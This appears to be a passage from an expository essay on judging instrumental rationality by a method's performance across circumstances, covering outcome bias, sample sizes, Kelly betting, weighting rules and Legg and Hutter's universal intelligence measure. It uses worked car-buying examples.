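# Instrumental rationality judged by performance across circumstances, and its relation to intelligence as prediction

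## Instrumental rationality, methods and circumstances

Instrumental rationality is the choice of means that serve one's goals, whatever those goals are. Philosophers, psychologists and economists study it and disagree about what it requires. Some look at how well a person's intentions fit her beliefs and aims. Others look at results, and count a way of choosing as rational if the people who use it tend to get what they want. The second view suggests testing a way of choosing by using it repeatedly in different situations and seeing how well it does. Much the same test appears in the study of intelligence, which some researchers define as success across many situations and others as the capacity to predict.

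Suppose one buyer pays a mechanic to inspect each used car she likes and buys the first that passes, while another skips the mechanic and buys the lowest-mileage car he can afford. Both want a car that runs, for as little money as possible. A natural way to find out which method serves this goal better is to compare many purchases made under each, from both honest and dishonest sellers. A single purchase is not enough, because a careless buyer sometimes gets a good car, and the buyers' reasons don't settle the question, because both can give sensible ones. Before making the comparison, we have to say what "serves" means, what exactly we are testing, and what counts as a different situation.

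### Coherence and success

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), someone displays instrumental rationality insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends. A means can be a cause of the end, as flicking a switch causes the light to go on, or a precondition, as registering for a conference is a precondition of attending it. It may also have only some chance of working. "Rational" is harder to define, because it can refer to what would make a person's attitudes and actions cohere with one another, or to what she has reason to do. Suppose a woman wants a gin and tonic more than anything else and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. If she intends to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, her intention coheres with her belief and her desire. But if her reasons depend on what would in fact satisfy her desires, she has no reason to drink it.

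Many philosophers concentrate on coherence and try to say exactly when a person lacks it. On a precise definition, a person is instrumentally incoherent if, at the same time, she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends the means, and does not intend the means. The definition requires her to believe the means is necessary because someone who intends to go to Alaska can sensibly refuse to fly there if she thinks the ship is cheaper. It includes "now" because a new student who intends to earn a doctorate need not already intend to submit the final paperwork, since she may trust herself to intend it when the time comes. Given all these conditions, as the philosopher Joseph Raz has noted, people may have very few opportunities to be incoherent in this way.

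So coherence is of little help with the two car buyers. A buyer is incoherent if he intends to get a car, believes that he must now intend to visit a seller, and does not intend to. But a person can coherently rely on either the mechanic or the mileage rule, so coherence does not rank one above the other. Results do not affect coherence either, since the petrol drinker was coherent before she drank and what happened afterwards could not change that.

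Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the discussion site LessWrong, instead defines instrumental rationality as "systematically achieving your values" in *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, and sometimes calls it "winning". He adds that winning need not be at others' expense, since a person's values include other people. By this standard the petrol drinker has done badly, however coherent her attitudes are. The word "systematically" matters because a buyer who picks a car blindfolded and gets a bargain has achieved his values once, but by a method that would not work reliably.

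Yudkowsky also describes rational agents as maximizing the expected value of a coherent utility function. Such agents assign consistent numbers to outcomes, weight them by probability and choose the action with the highest total. But he treats coherence as one candidate method for choosing well, to be judged by its success. He is interested in updating beliefs by the rules of probability because he expects the habit to make his beliefs more accurate. He concedes that nobody can carry out the full calculation on most real problems, and that theorists still dispute some of the rules. Where the formal theory is inadequate, he goes back to the plain words "truth" and "winning".

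### Rationality1 and rationality2

Psychologists came to a similar division through experiments. In the 1960s Peter Wason devised reasoning problems on which people made many logical errors, and he concluded that people are irrational. Later experiments found errors with probability as well. For example, someone may rate "Bill plays jazz" as less likely than "Bill is an accountant who plays jazz", although every accountant who plays jazz also plays jazz. The probability of A can never be lower than the probability of A and B together (P(A) ≥ P(A, B)).

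Whether such mistakes make people irrational depends on the standard. *From Is to Ought* (Elqayam and Over, 2016) describes a distinction that Jonathan Evans and David Over drew in a 1996 book between rationality1, which is achieving one's goals, and rationality2, which is conforming to a normative standard such as logic or probability theory. People often have rationality1 without rationality2, and Elqayam and Over regard rationality1 as the basic kind. According to *Cognitive success* (Schurz, 2014), Evans and Over count a method of reasoning or decision-making as instrumentally rational if it is reliable and efficient for achieving a person's own goals. "Reliable" can be read as how often the method works and "efficient" as how little time, money and thought it takes, so the mechanic may well make car buying more reliable but less efficient.

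A car buyer can have one kind of rationality without the other. She might think a certain car is fairly unlikely to break down this year, but quite likely to break down this year because of a worn timing belt. This is the same mistake as the one made by the person judging Bill. But if her worry about the belt leads her to turn down a car that would have failed, she has still served her goal. Another buyer may have probabilities that are perfectly consistent with one another, but overpay every time because they are all based on a five-year-old price guide.

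Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater, who defend probability theory as the standard for human reasoning, reject the split. According to Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, Oaksford and Chater object that instrumental rationality itself needs a justification, which has to be normative. If so, rationality1 cannot be free of norms. Elqayam and Evans reply by separating two uses of "ought". One evaluates a state of affairs, as in "Poverty should not exist". The other directs an action, as in "You must take the second exit from the roundabout", which binds the driver only because of where the driver wants to go. They hold that claims about achieving goals need only the directing kind.

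Schurz's analysis shows what is right on each side. He sets the reasoning out as a means-end inference:

1. A is a norm or a value.
2. B is a necessary or optimal means of achieving A.
3. Therefore B is a derived norm or value.

Experience can support or undermine the premise about means, because it is a factual claim. The premise about A isn't factual, so Oaksford and Chater are right that the argument needs a value. But that value can be the buyer's own goal, and the conclusion is then conditional: if you want a running car cheaply, you should hire the mechanic. No record of purchases could show that anyone ought to want a cheap car. The same limit applies to appalling goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. Pressing the button is an excellent means to his end. Philosophers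 who tie reasons to what has independent value deny that he ought to press it, and no test of how well the button works could prove them wrong.

Because of its second line, Schurz's inference holds for necessary and optimal means but not for means that are merely sufficient. Suppose someone ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would get her there, but the ticket costs more than the job pays, and a merchant ship will carry her free. She shouldn't fly just because the plane would get her to Alaska. Similarly, we can't conclude that a method is instrumentally rational just because its users usually reach their goal. A test of instrumental rationality has to compare the method with the alternatives. Even if most inspected cars run, that is a reason to use the mechanic only if buyers would have done worse with the other rules available to them.

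### Acts, methods and persons

People apply the word "rational" to acts, methods and persons, and results bear differently on each. An act is a single choice in one situation, such as buying a particular car, and an observer can later learn little beyond how it turned out. A method is a repeatable way of forming beliefs or choosing actions, such as a rule, strategy, algorithm or heuristic (a rule of thumb). For example, different buyers in different towns can follow the method "Buy the first car that passes an inspection", and an observer can collect their results.

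A person is harder to test than a method, because she has many methods, switches between them, learns from her mistakes and changes her goals. If her purchases improve over twenty years, she may have had a good rule from the start, or she may have had a bad one and dropped it. A method stays the same from trial to trial, at least if the tester has written it down, so it is the natural thing to test repeatedly.

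Yudkowsky also arrives at methods, but by considering how the word "rational" is used. He points out that "It's rational to eat vegetables" loses almost nothing if one says "It's useful to eat vegetables" instead. People need the word "rational" for general claims about the ways of thinking that systematically produce truth or value. In a comment on a later essay, Yudkowsky (2012), in *Rationality*, says that once one has removed "rational" from every sentence that can do without it, the remaining uses concern cognitive algorithms. He says that he is narrowing the definition in a way he finds useful and that he has not seen others do the same. Because his argument is a proposal about how to use a word, it does not show that judgements about single acts are confused. One can still ask whether a buyer chose sensibly, given what she knew at the time.

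One difficulty in testing a method is describing it. "Buy a good car" is too vague to test, because two observers could not agree on whether a buyer had followed it. A single purchase also fits many descriptions. Someone who has a small Toyota inspected in the rain and then buys it has followed "inspect first", "buy small cars" and "buy in wet weather", and those rules may perform very differently. Testers need to choose the description before looking at the results, or they can always find one that makes their preferred method look good.

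How well a method works also depends on who uses it. In an example from the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, someone asks Professor Procrastinate to review a book. He can write the review only if he accepts the commission, but even if he accepts, he is very unlikely to write it. Professor Dispatch would almost certainly write it, so accepting is a much better means to a finished review for Dispatch than for Procrastinate. Similarly, the inspection rule works less well for car buyers who lose patience after two failed inspections and take the next car regardless. A tester can score the rule as written or as impatient people carry it out, and the two methods of scoring may disagree about which of two rules is better.

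### Circumstances and scores

A circumstance is a situation in which someone tries a method. It includes the facts, the information available to that person and the payoffs. In formal work it is usually called an "environment". For the car buyers, it includes how many of the cars have hidden faults, whether the mileage readings are accurate and what a mechanic charges. A score is a number that measures how far the method achieved the goal in one trial.

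Suppose each buyer starts with $10,000, every car costs $8,000, an inspection costs $200, and the score is the money left once the buyer has a car that runs. If all the cars are sound, the inspecting buyer ends with $1,800 and the mileage buyer with $2,000. Now suppose the first car each buyer picks has a fault that costs $2,000 to repair and that only an inspection would reveal. The inspecting buyer rejects that car, pays to inspect a second one, finds it sound and buys it, ending with $1,600. The mileage buyer buys the faulty car, pays for the repair and ends with nothing, so the inspecting buyer now scores higher even though neither buyer has changed method.

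Researchers who study heuristics as adaptations treat this dependence as central. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in its account of adaptive rationality that a heuristic's success depends on the specific environment, so an analysis of the heuristic has to describe the environment too. A claim that a method is instrumentally rational is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environment in which the method is used.

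It is also incomplete without a goal. Schurz notes that success has an objective part, which depends on the environment, and a subjective part, which depends on the goals the assessor assumes. A buyer who must drive to a new job tomorrow cares about hours as much as dollars. If every hour of delay lowers a method's score, the mileage rule may beat the inspection rule on the same set of purchases, even where faults are fairly common. A score that leaves out something the buyer cares about measures how well a method serves someone with different goals.

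Epistemic rationality is forming beliefs in ways that make them accurate and fitted to the evidence. Yudkowsky describes it as "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs". One can test methods of forming beliefs much as one tests methods of choosing, for instance by comparing a mechanic's forecasts of repair costs with the later bills. This comparison doesn't measure whether the mechanic's customers bought the right cars, though Schurz argues that finding relevant truths efficiently is useful for almost any practical purpose.

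Some people use "intelligence" interchangeably with "rationality", according to another entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Psychologists use "general intelligence", or *g*, for the statistical factor behind the positive correlations between scores on different mental tests. Other researchers mean an agent's ability to achieve goals in many environments, which is close to the success reading of instrumental rationality. Still others mean predictive capacity, the ability to forecast accurately what will happen, including what would follow from each available action. A buyer could be strong in one of these respects and weak in another, and there is dispute over which of them should be called intelligence. The proposal to follow many purchases and compare the results therefore raises the questions of whether repeated performance can show that a method is rational and, if it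 can, whether showing this is the same as measuring intelligence.

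## Why a single result cannot judge a method

A careless buyer sometimes gets a good car, and a careful buyer sometimes gets a bad one, because the result depends partly on the buyer's method and partly on things the buyer could not see.

Decision analysts regard it as elementary that one result is not enough to judge a method. The psychologist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that every decision under uncertainty is a bet, and that we should evaluate it by the stakes and the odds. Other people accept the point easily but have trouble applying it.

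### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man who has stopped working because of chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died from it. Across all the matched pairs of cases, decisions that turned out well scored 0.70 points higher. The students saw both versions of each case, and many repeated the rating they remembered giving earlier, which probably reduced the difference. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes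 should affect the ratings. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the effect.

A physician may know things that a questionnaire leaves out, so a patient's death could reasonably make us suspect that he had ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment, about a man choosing between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from 30 to −30, 40 participants rated the gamble 7.5 on average if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing. In other versions, he took the $200 and then learned what the wheel would have given him. Participants rated this choice 15.1 on average if he would have won nothing and 9.3 if he would have won $300, although he had the same $200 either way.

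The effect extended from decisions to the people who made them. In a further experiment, participants predicted a physician's future competence, knowing that other staff performed the operation and that the physician had not chosen them. Baron and Hershey excluded the predictions of anyone who thought the outcome was relevant. The remaining participants still rated the successful physicians 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. The difference was small, but it should have been zero. Baron and Hershey suspected that a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. They found signs of this when a physician made the decision but not when the patient did, so it can be only part of the explanation.

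Twenty students is a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could repeat a rating they had given to another. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.1 standard deviations. When the patient made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90. The replication used only one scenario. It also had no group that rated the decision without knowing the outcome, so it can't show whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them.

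It also complicates the word "bias". Only 44 participants said that the outcome should not count, and they too rated the successful decision higher (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought it should count, so they may have been applying a principle they believed in, whereas Baron and Hershey's students mostly broke one they had accepted. The principle may still be a bad one, and if many people hold it, they will often mistake luck for merit. *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments* (Hong and Henrich, 2026) reports that participants similarly gave too much credit to skill and effort, and too little to chance, when they explained success and failure.

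### What one outcome can show

Baron and Hershey think that outcomes are sometimes relevant. If we know only that a decision ended in disaster, we can reasonably suspect that someone decided badly, because the outcome is a clue to what the decision-maker knew. The decision-maker can also learn something from the outcome about the odds she will face next time.

Their last experiment set this kind of learning against the outcome bias. They asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing a deck of cards for them both, with $20 each if the next card was red. One deck had 26 red and 26 black cards, and nobody knew the proportions in the other. In two of the conditions, the classmate drew first from the unknown deck and then from the known one, winning both times in one condition and losing both times in the other. If the classmate began by treating every proportion in the unknown deck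 as equally likely, drawing a red card from it raises the chance that the next will be red from 1/2 to 2/3, and drawing a black card lowers it to 1/3. So switching to the known deck was a better choice after a loss than after a win. But after the two wins, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them and 1 became less willing, while after the two losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

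Bronfman, in *Rationality in Hindsight*, goes further than Baron and Hershey and argues that a prediction's failure is some evidence that it was irrational, even for someone who knows exactly what the predictor knew. Suppose you have read everything about whether a basketball star will stay in Cleveland or move to Miami, and you conclude that the evidence favours Cleveland. You may be sure what the evidence is and still be unsure what it supports. Bronfman compares ideal reasoning to an expert's opinion. If you assume that a good lawyer thinks a ruling is lawful, you should be more confident that it is. Likewise, if you assume that ideal reasoning favours the player's staying, you should be more confident that he will stay. So if he leaves, you should be less confident that it was rational to expect him to stay.

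Some invented numbers show how much less. Say you are 80% sure that good reasoning from your evidence gives Cleveland a 70% chance, and you think that otherwise it gives Cleveland 30%. When the player chooses Miami, your confidence that you read the evidence correctly should fall to (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If you reason in the same way about five similar and unconnected cases and get all five wrong, it should fall to about 5%. So a forecaster who keeps failing can't keep blaming misleading evidence. This doesn't excuse the people who rated the roulette gambles, because Baron and Hershey had told them the exact odds.

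### Luck that repetition removes

People often say that rationality promotes success, bad luck aside. In *Rationality, Success, and Luck*, Neta (2021) argues that we cannot use this slogan to define rationality as whatever property promotes success, or to define success as whatever rationality promotes. He adds that some kinds of luck can break the connection between rationality and success while others leave it intact. To explain the difference, he argues, we should treat rationality and success as two related aspects of something more fundamental.

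Suppose a car buyer hires a mechanic who inspects the wrong car, and the car she takes home happens to be sound. She used a sensible method and got what she wanted, but the method did not contribute to her success. Now suppose she is lucky to live in a town with an honest mechanic, who inspects the right car. Luck gave her the opportunity, but her method still explains her success. In *Succeeding Competently*, von Kriegstein proposes a condition for achievements that separates the two cases. On his account, someone reaches a goal competently only if her actions make success likely and she acts that way for that reason. The first case fails this condition because inspecting the wrong car did not make success likely.

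Of the two leading philosophical accounts of luck, one treats a lucky event as one outside the person's control, and the other as one that could easily have failed to happen. *What luck is not* (2008) argues that neither feature is necessary or sufficient. Someone testing a method can use a rougher definition and count as luck whatever changes the score between trials while the method and the circumstance stay the same. By that definition the mechanic's mix-up is luck, since it will rarely happen again. His honesty is part of the circumstance, because the buyer will benefit from it however often she buys a car in that town.

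### How many trials are enough

Suppose method A succeeds 55% of the time and method B 50%, and each gets one trial. Half the time, both succeed or both fail. A beats B 27.5% of the time (0.55 × 0.50), and B beats A 22.5% of the time (0.50 × 0.45), so when there is a winner, it is the better method only 55% of the time. Even after 100 trials of each, B will be ahead about 22% of the time.

Statisticians calculate how many trials a comparison needs from two error rates. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when the methods are equally good, in either direction, and to demand an 80% chance (called the power of the test) of detecting the difference if it is real. These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, a standard error being the typical amount by which chance shifts the measured difference. The true difference of 0.05 then has to be 2.80 standard errors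 wide. The variance of a single success-or-failure trial is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so the number of trials of each method is:

n = 2.80² × (0.55 × 0.45 + 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

Halving the difference between the methods roughly quadruples the number of purchases needed to tell them apart, because that number varies with the inverse square of the difference. Most people buy far fewer than 1,560 cars, so hardly anyone can learn from their own purchases which of two decent rules is slightly better. To find out, they have to pool their results with other people's.

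Trying both methods on the same cases usually reduces the number needed. If both methods succeed on 45% of cases, both fail on 40%, only A succeeds on 10% and only B succeeds on 5%, the success rates are still 55% and 50%. But both methods now face the same easy and hard cases, so the luck of drawing them cancels out. Only the 15% of cases on which the methods differ affect the comparison. The variance of the difference falls from 0.4975 to 0.1475 (0.15 − 0.05²), and about 460 cases are enough. The size of the reduction depends on how strongly the two methods' results are correlated. If they are unrelated, the number needed is 1,560 again.

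Comparing two methods on the same case is straightforward for forecasts, since two mechanics can examine the same car and the later repair bills will show who was right. It is often impossible for actions, because a patient can't both have an operation and not have it. Testers then do best to assign methods at random, so that the groups using them don't differ systematically. If people choose their own methods, the results reflect both the method's merit and the advantages of the people who chose it. *Rationality and Winning*, an essay on LessWrong, gives inheriting a billion dollars as a reliable way to succeed. It concludes that rationality predicts success only when advantages like this are equal, and only weakly at the levels of rationality people can now be trained to reach.

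The figure of 1,560 also depends on every trial scoring either 1 or 0. Judging a method whose rare losses are enormous takes far more trials. A method that earns $1 with probability 99% and loses $200 with probability 1% loses about a dollar a round on average, but someone who uses it 50 times has a 60% chance of seeing only gains.

### Repetition and variation

Suppose 5% of used cars in one town have the hidden fault that costs $2,000 to repair. With the same starting sum and prices as in the earlier example, buyers who go by mileage finish with $1,900 on average, while those who keep inspecting until a car passes finish with about $1,790. In any single case, the buyer who inspects may finish with more, but after enough purchases the averages will settle near these figures and the mileage rule will do better.

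In a second town 20% of the cars have the fault. There the inspecting buyers average $1,750 and the mileage buyers $1,600. The two rules break even when about 11% of cars are faulty. A million purchases in the first town would tell us the mileage rule's advantage there to within a few dollars and nothing about the second town. Repetition in one circumstance averages out luck. To learn the scope of a method, meaning the range of circumstances in which it does well, we have to vary the circumstances, and a small number of trials in each of many towns may be more informative than a huge number in one. (How much each town should count towards an overall verdict is a further choice, the choice of a weighting.)

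In practice it isn't always clear which of these a tester has done. Repetition removes luck only to the extent that the luck is independent from trial to trial. If a flood damages half the used cars in a region, a thousand purchases made there that year are all exposed to the same flood. For judging how the method copes with floods, they are closer to one trial than to a thousand.

### A bet with two verdicts

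How trials are repeated can matter as much as how many there are. Suppose a bet on a fair coin multiplies a person's whole wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The two factors average 1.05, so mean wealth grows by 5% a round. If a thousand people each play once, their combined wealth will very probably grow.

Suppose one person plays 100 rounds, staking everything each time. A head and a tail, in either order, multiply her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. The median result is 50 of each, which leaves her with 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5% of what she started with. Mean wealth is more than 130 times the starting amount, because a very few players get far more heads than tails and become extremely rich. She needs at least 56 heads to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. If she instead staked a fixed $100 each time, winning $50 or losing $40, and had enough in reserve to cover the losses,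 she would need only 45 heads, and her chance of finishing ahead would be about 86%.

Ole Peters, a physicist who works on the foundations of economics, argues that the mean is a misleading guide to whether accepting the bet is a good method, because it averages over many people playing side by side, while one person plays a sequence of rounds. In his view, she should judge the bet by how her wealth grows over time. Its long-run growth factor is the square root of 0.9 per round, a loss of about 5%, so she should decline. Peters calls a process non-ergodic when the average over people differs from the average over time, and he holds that economists went wrong by treating the two as interchangeable.

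Defenders of expected utility theory reply that it requires maximizing expected utility, not expected money, and an extra dollar is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one. If her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, taking the bet changes her expected utility by (ln 1.5 + ln 0.6) / 2, or about −0.05, so she declines it under the existing theory. The economist Paul Samuelson also objected that a long sequence of bets doesn't oblige anyone to care about growth rates. A person who values each dollar equally should accept, since for her the small chance of an immense fortune outweighs probable ruin.

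Both sides can use a rule that John Kelly published in 1956, which is to stake the fraction of one's wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth. For this coin the fraction is one quarter. Each round then multiplies wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, and median wealth after 100 rounds is about 1.86 times the start. Staking half leaves the median where it began, and staking more makes it shrink. Peters thinks the Kelly rule is right because it gives the fastest growth over time. Expected utility theorists think it is right for people with logarithmic utility, and that others should stake a larger or smaller fraction. The mathematics does not settle which view is correct. But anyone judging how "accept the bet" performs must first specify whether winnings carry over from one round to the next, and whether the goal is a high average or a good result for the typical player.

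### The record of scientific methods

In the 1980s, the philosopher Larry Laudan proposed judging scientific methods by their results. On his view, which he called normative naturalism, a rule such as "Prefer double-blind experiments" is short for "If you want to reach a certain cognitive goal, prefer double-blind experiments." This conditional is correct if following the rule is the most likely way to reach the goal, and the history of science can show whether it is. Philosophers of method would then need only evidence about what has worked, not special insight into reason.

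Grüne-Yanoff (2020) defends a similar view in *Justifying method choice*. He regards scientific methods as heuristics, which save effort but sometimes fail, and tend to fail in particular conditions. For instance, an experiment that holds the known background variables constant can still give a wrong answer if an unknown variable affects the result, but a search for every possible influence might never end. He argues that to justify a choice of method, a scientist has to specify both the goal and the context. A model meant to explain a pattern that many systems share should leave out most details of any one system, while a model of one particular event may need those details. Whether a method serves the goal in that context is an empirical question.

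The historical record is hard to interpret because scientists don't assign methods to problems at random. If they use a method mostly on the easiest problems, its record will make it look better than it is. Better comparisons can reduce this practical difficulty.

A deeper objection is that a method's good record is a reason to use it tomorrow only if the future will resemble the past. Believing that it will means trusting induction, which is itself a method. Induction has worked well so far, but citing its record assumes that records matter, which is the point in doubt. The same circular argument would also support the opposite method. Someone who always expects past patterns to reverse can take his repeated failures as a sign that his predictions are about to succeed.

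Laudan accepted that we need a starting rule, and proposed this one: means that have promoted an end more often than their rivals will probably go on doing so. He chose it because all parties to the debates about scientific method already accept it. This is a fair reply to them, but not to a sceptic about induction. Grüne-Yanoff argues that even our standards for deciding whether a means-end claim has enough evidence depend on our purposes. His argument helps against critics who think instrumental rationality must rest on a goal-free kind, but it doesn't remove the circularity, since we would still rely on past evidence that those standards serve our purposes. (Schurz's theory of meta-induction is an attempt to do better.) The problem applies to buying a car as much as to science. However, it gives no reason to prefer a method with a bad record, and anyone who tests methods has already decided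 to learn from experience.

### Losing rationally

A different objection is that even trustworthy records don't measure rationality, because what is rational for a person to do depends on what she could have known. In a sufficiently misleading world, a rational person will fail again and again. Philosophers imagine a demon who arranges things so that careful reasoning leads to false beliefs and careless reasoning to true ones. Sylvan (2013), in *Internalist Values and the Fundamental Epistemic Value*, observes that rationality still seems to have real value in that world, although the more rational beliefs there are less reliable. A more ordinary example is a town where all the mechanics secretly take bribes to pass bad cars. A newcomer who pays for an inspection does worse than one who doesn't bother, but she seems no less sensible.

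The usual reply is that rationality aims at expected or systematic success, and that actual success is only a sign of rationality. In the discussion of *Rationality and Winning*, one commenter describes a planet where nearly everyone is miserable and the only way to get rich is a lottery whose tickets cost more than they are worth on average. All the rich people bought tickets, but buying one is still a bad method because buyers lose money on average.

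This resolves the lottery case, but the case of the bribed mechanics is harder, because buyers who get an inspection there do worse on average too. The answer depends on which probabilities we use to calculate the expected result. The person's own probabilities make the standard too lenient, since a gambler who is certain that his system works would meet it even with bets he goes on to lose. If we use the true frequencies in the town instead, we fault a newcomer for not knowing something she had no way to know. The more plausible option is to use the probabilities that her evidence supports. In most towns where mechanics seem honest, they are, so getting an inspection has a good expected result for someone with her evidence, even though it tends to turn out badly in her town.

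If the faults appear within a month, the newcomer will notice after a few purchases that inspected cars are no better. If she keeps paying for inspections after that, she is no longer blameless. A rational person will keep losing indefinitely only if she can't see her losses, if the tricks change as fast as she learns them, or if she has nothing better to switch to. Worlds like that are possible, and repeating the test inside one would never show the merit of careful reasoning. To credit the newcomer's method, a tester has to look beyond her town to other places where people could have had the same evidence, and decide how much the crooked towns should count among them.

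## How scores from different circumstances are combined

Suppose the newcomer might settle in either an honest town or a crooked one, where bribed mechanics pass every car. In both towns, 20% of the cars have the hidden fault. In an honest town, buyers who inspect finish with $1,750 on average and buyers who go by mileage finish with $1,600, as before. In a crooked town, buyers who inspect spend $200 on a worthless report and finish with $1,400, while those who go by mileage still finish with $1,600. Inspecting therefore gains $150 in an honest town and loses $200 in a crooked one, so it does better on average if fewer than about 43% of towns are crooked (150/350). Two people can agree on all these scores and still disagree about which rule is better, because they disagree about how common crooked towns are.

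Which agent does best overall can depend on any of four choices the tester has to make: which circumstances to include, how to put the scores on a common scale, how much each circumstance counts, and what rule to use to combine the scores.

### Four ways to read one table

Suppose a tester tries three methods in four circumstances and scores them from 0 to 10.

| Method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average | Lowest score | Greatest regret |
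|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 7.5 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.75 | 3 | 3 |

The least controversial rule is dominance. One method dominates another if it scores at least as high in every circumstance and higher in at least one. C would dominate a method that scored 9, 7, 7 and 2, and nobody who cares only about these scores would have a reason to use that method instead of C. But dominance doesn't rank A, B and C, because each scores higher than each of the others in at least one circumstance.

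A weighted average always gives a ranking. The tester assigns each circumstance a weight, with all the weights summing to 1, then multiplies each score by the weight of its circumstance and adds the results. If all four circumstances get a weight of 0.25, A ranks first with an average of 7.5.

In decision theory, "maximin" is the rule of choosing the method whose lowest score is highest. B wins under this rule because it never scores below 6. Maximin needs no weights, which helps when nobody knows how likely the circumstances are, or when an opponent will choose the circumstance. But it ignores every score except each method's lowest. If A scored 5.9 in the fourth circumstance, B would still win, although A would be only a tenth of a point behind there and four points ahead in the other three.

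Someone who prefers averages can also say that maximin corrects for badly chosen scores. If B looks attractive because a score of 0 means bankruptcy, the tester should have recorded a much lower score, such as −20. A's average would then be 2.5, so averaging would also put B ahead of A, although C would now come first with 6.75. This is a good reply when the weights are known, but without them the tester can't calculate an average.

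The last column uses regret, which is the gap between a method's score and the best score that any compared method reached in the same circumstance. The best scores in the four circumstances are 10, 10, 10 and 6, so A's regrets are 0, 0, 0 and 6, B's are 4, 4, 4 and 0, and C's are 1, 2, 3 and 3. Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the method whose greatest regret is smallest. Here that method is C, which is not the best in any circumstance but is never more than 3 points behind the best.

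Under minimax regret, the ranking of two methods can depend on a third that nobody would use. Suppose the tester adds a method D that scores 0, 0, 0 and 10. D raises the best score in the fourth circumstance to 10, so C's greatest regret rises to 7 while B's stays at 4, and B replaces C as the winner. Critics of the rule find this absurd because neither B nor C has changed. Its defenders can answer that D's score shows how much was achievable in the fourth circumstance, and that C falls well short of it. Either way, a tester who reports regrets has to report which methods she compared.

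### Weights, scales and time

Equal weights are an assumption like any other. Let *w* be the weight of the fourth circumstance, and let the other three share the rest equally. The averages are then:

- A: 10(1 − *w*)
- B: 6
- C: 8 − 5*w*

A has the best average when *w* is below 0.4, and B has the best when *w* is above 0.4. At 0.4, all three methods average 6. C never has the best average alone when the other three circumstances have equal weights, but it can when their weights are unequal. With weights of 0.5, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.4, C averages 6.45, while A and B still average 6.

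A tester can change the weights without noticing. Suppose the fourth circumstance is "bad weather" and she lists rain and snow separately, with the same scores in each. If she weights all five circumstances equally, bad weather now counts for 0.4 instead of 0.25. A no longer leads, although the methods and the weather are the same. Maximin and minimax regret are unaffected, because a repeated column changes neither the lowest score nor the greatest regret.

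The choice of scale can have the same effect. Doubling every score in the fourth circumstance, perhaps by recording them in a different currency, also produces a three-way tie. Adding 10 points to every score there doesn't change the order of the averages or any of the regrets, but it raises A's lowest score to 10, so A wins by maximin. An average therefore requires a unit that means the same thing in every circumstance, and maximin requires a common zero as well. Dollars may provide both for car buyers, but it is much harder to say how many dollars in a car purchase equal one correct diagnosis in a hospital.

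Even a single score usually combines several results, because a method's rewards arrive over time. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare two agents (anything that observes and acts is an agent). One quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, earning 0.2 a round, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 936 to 900. A tester has to decide when to stop counting, or how much to discount later rewards, before saying which agent did better.

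### A weighting over every computable environment

Legg and Hutter wanted a score that did not depend on anyone's selection of tasks. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

This is a weighted average like the one in the table, except that the table has infinitely many columns and the weights add up to less than 1. (Whether the result deserves the name "intelligence" is a separate question.)

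The symbol π stands for the agent, which corresponds to a method. The agent takes in everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. Legg and Hutter don't restrict how it does this.

μ stands for an environment, which gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given what has happened so far. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads 90% of the time, that policy is right only 18% of the time, and guessing two heads is right 81% of the time. A player who keeps count of the results and adjusts their guesses can do well in both environments.

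E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward can never exceed 1. These environments can still be random, since a computer can calculate the probabilities of coin tosses without being able to predict the outcomes. The limit on total reward puts scores from different environments on a common scale. It also handles the timing of rewards, because each environment has its own schedule for distributing a limited total reward.

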